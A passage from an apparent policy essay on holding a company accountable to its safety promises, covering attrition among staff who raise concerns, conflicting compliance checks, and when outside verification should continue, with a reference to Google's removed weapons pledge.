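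Suppose 40 people raise concerns in a year and 12 of them leave, when only 10 per cent of similar colleagues do. If the two groups were equally likely to leave, a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 2,000 times. The company would then need to use exit interviews to find out whether those 12 had lost promotions or had decided that the company was too dangerous to work for. The first would call for action against particular managers, and the second for another look at the company's strategy.

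The four checks can also conflict. If the company closes 95 per cent of concerns on time but management refuses every request for a delay, it is probably resolving small complaints promptly and ignoring those that would be expensive to fix. The custodian should therefore publish separate figures for concerns that could affect a launch date.

Management and staff should agree at the start when the detailed checks will end. The checks might continue until the company has completed three launches in a row in which every request was answered and nobody was penalized for making one, and resume if the chief executive changes. After the detailed checks end, someone outside the company should still confirm once a year that each promise is in force. Google's weapons pledge would have passed six of these yearly checks before the company removed it.
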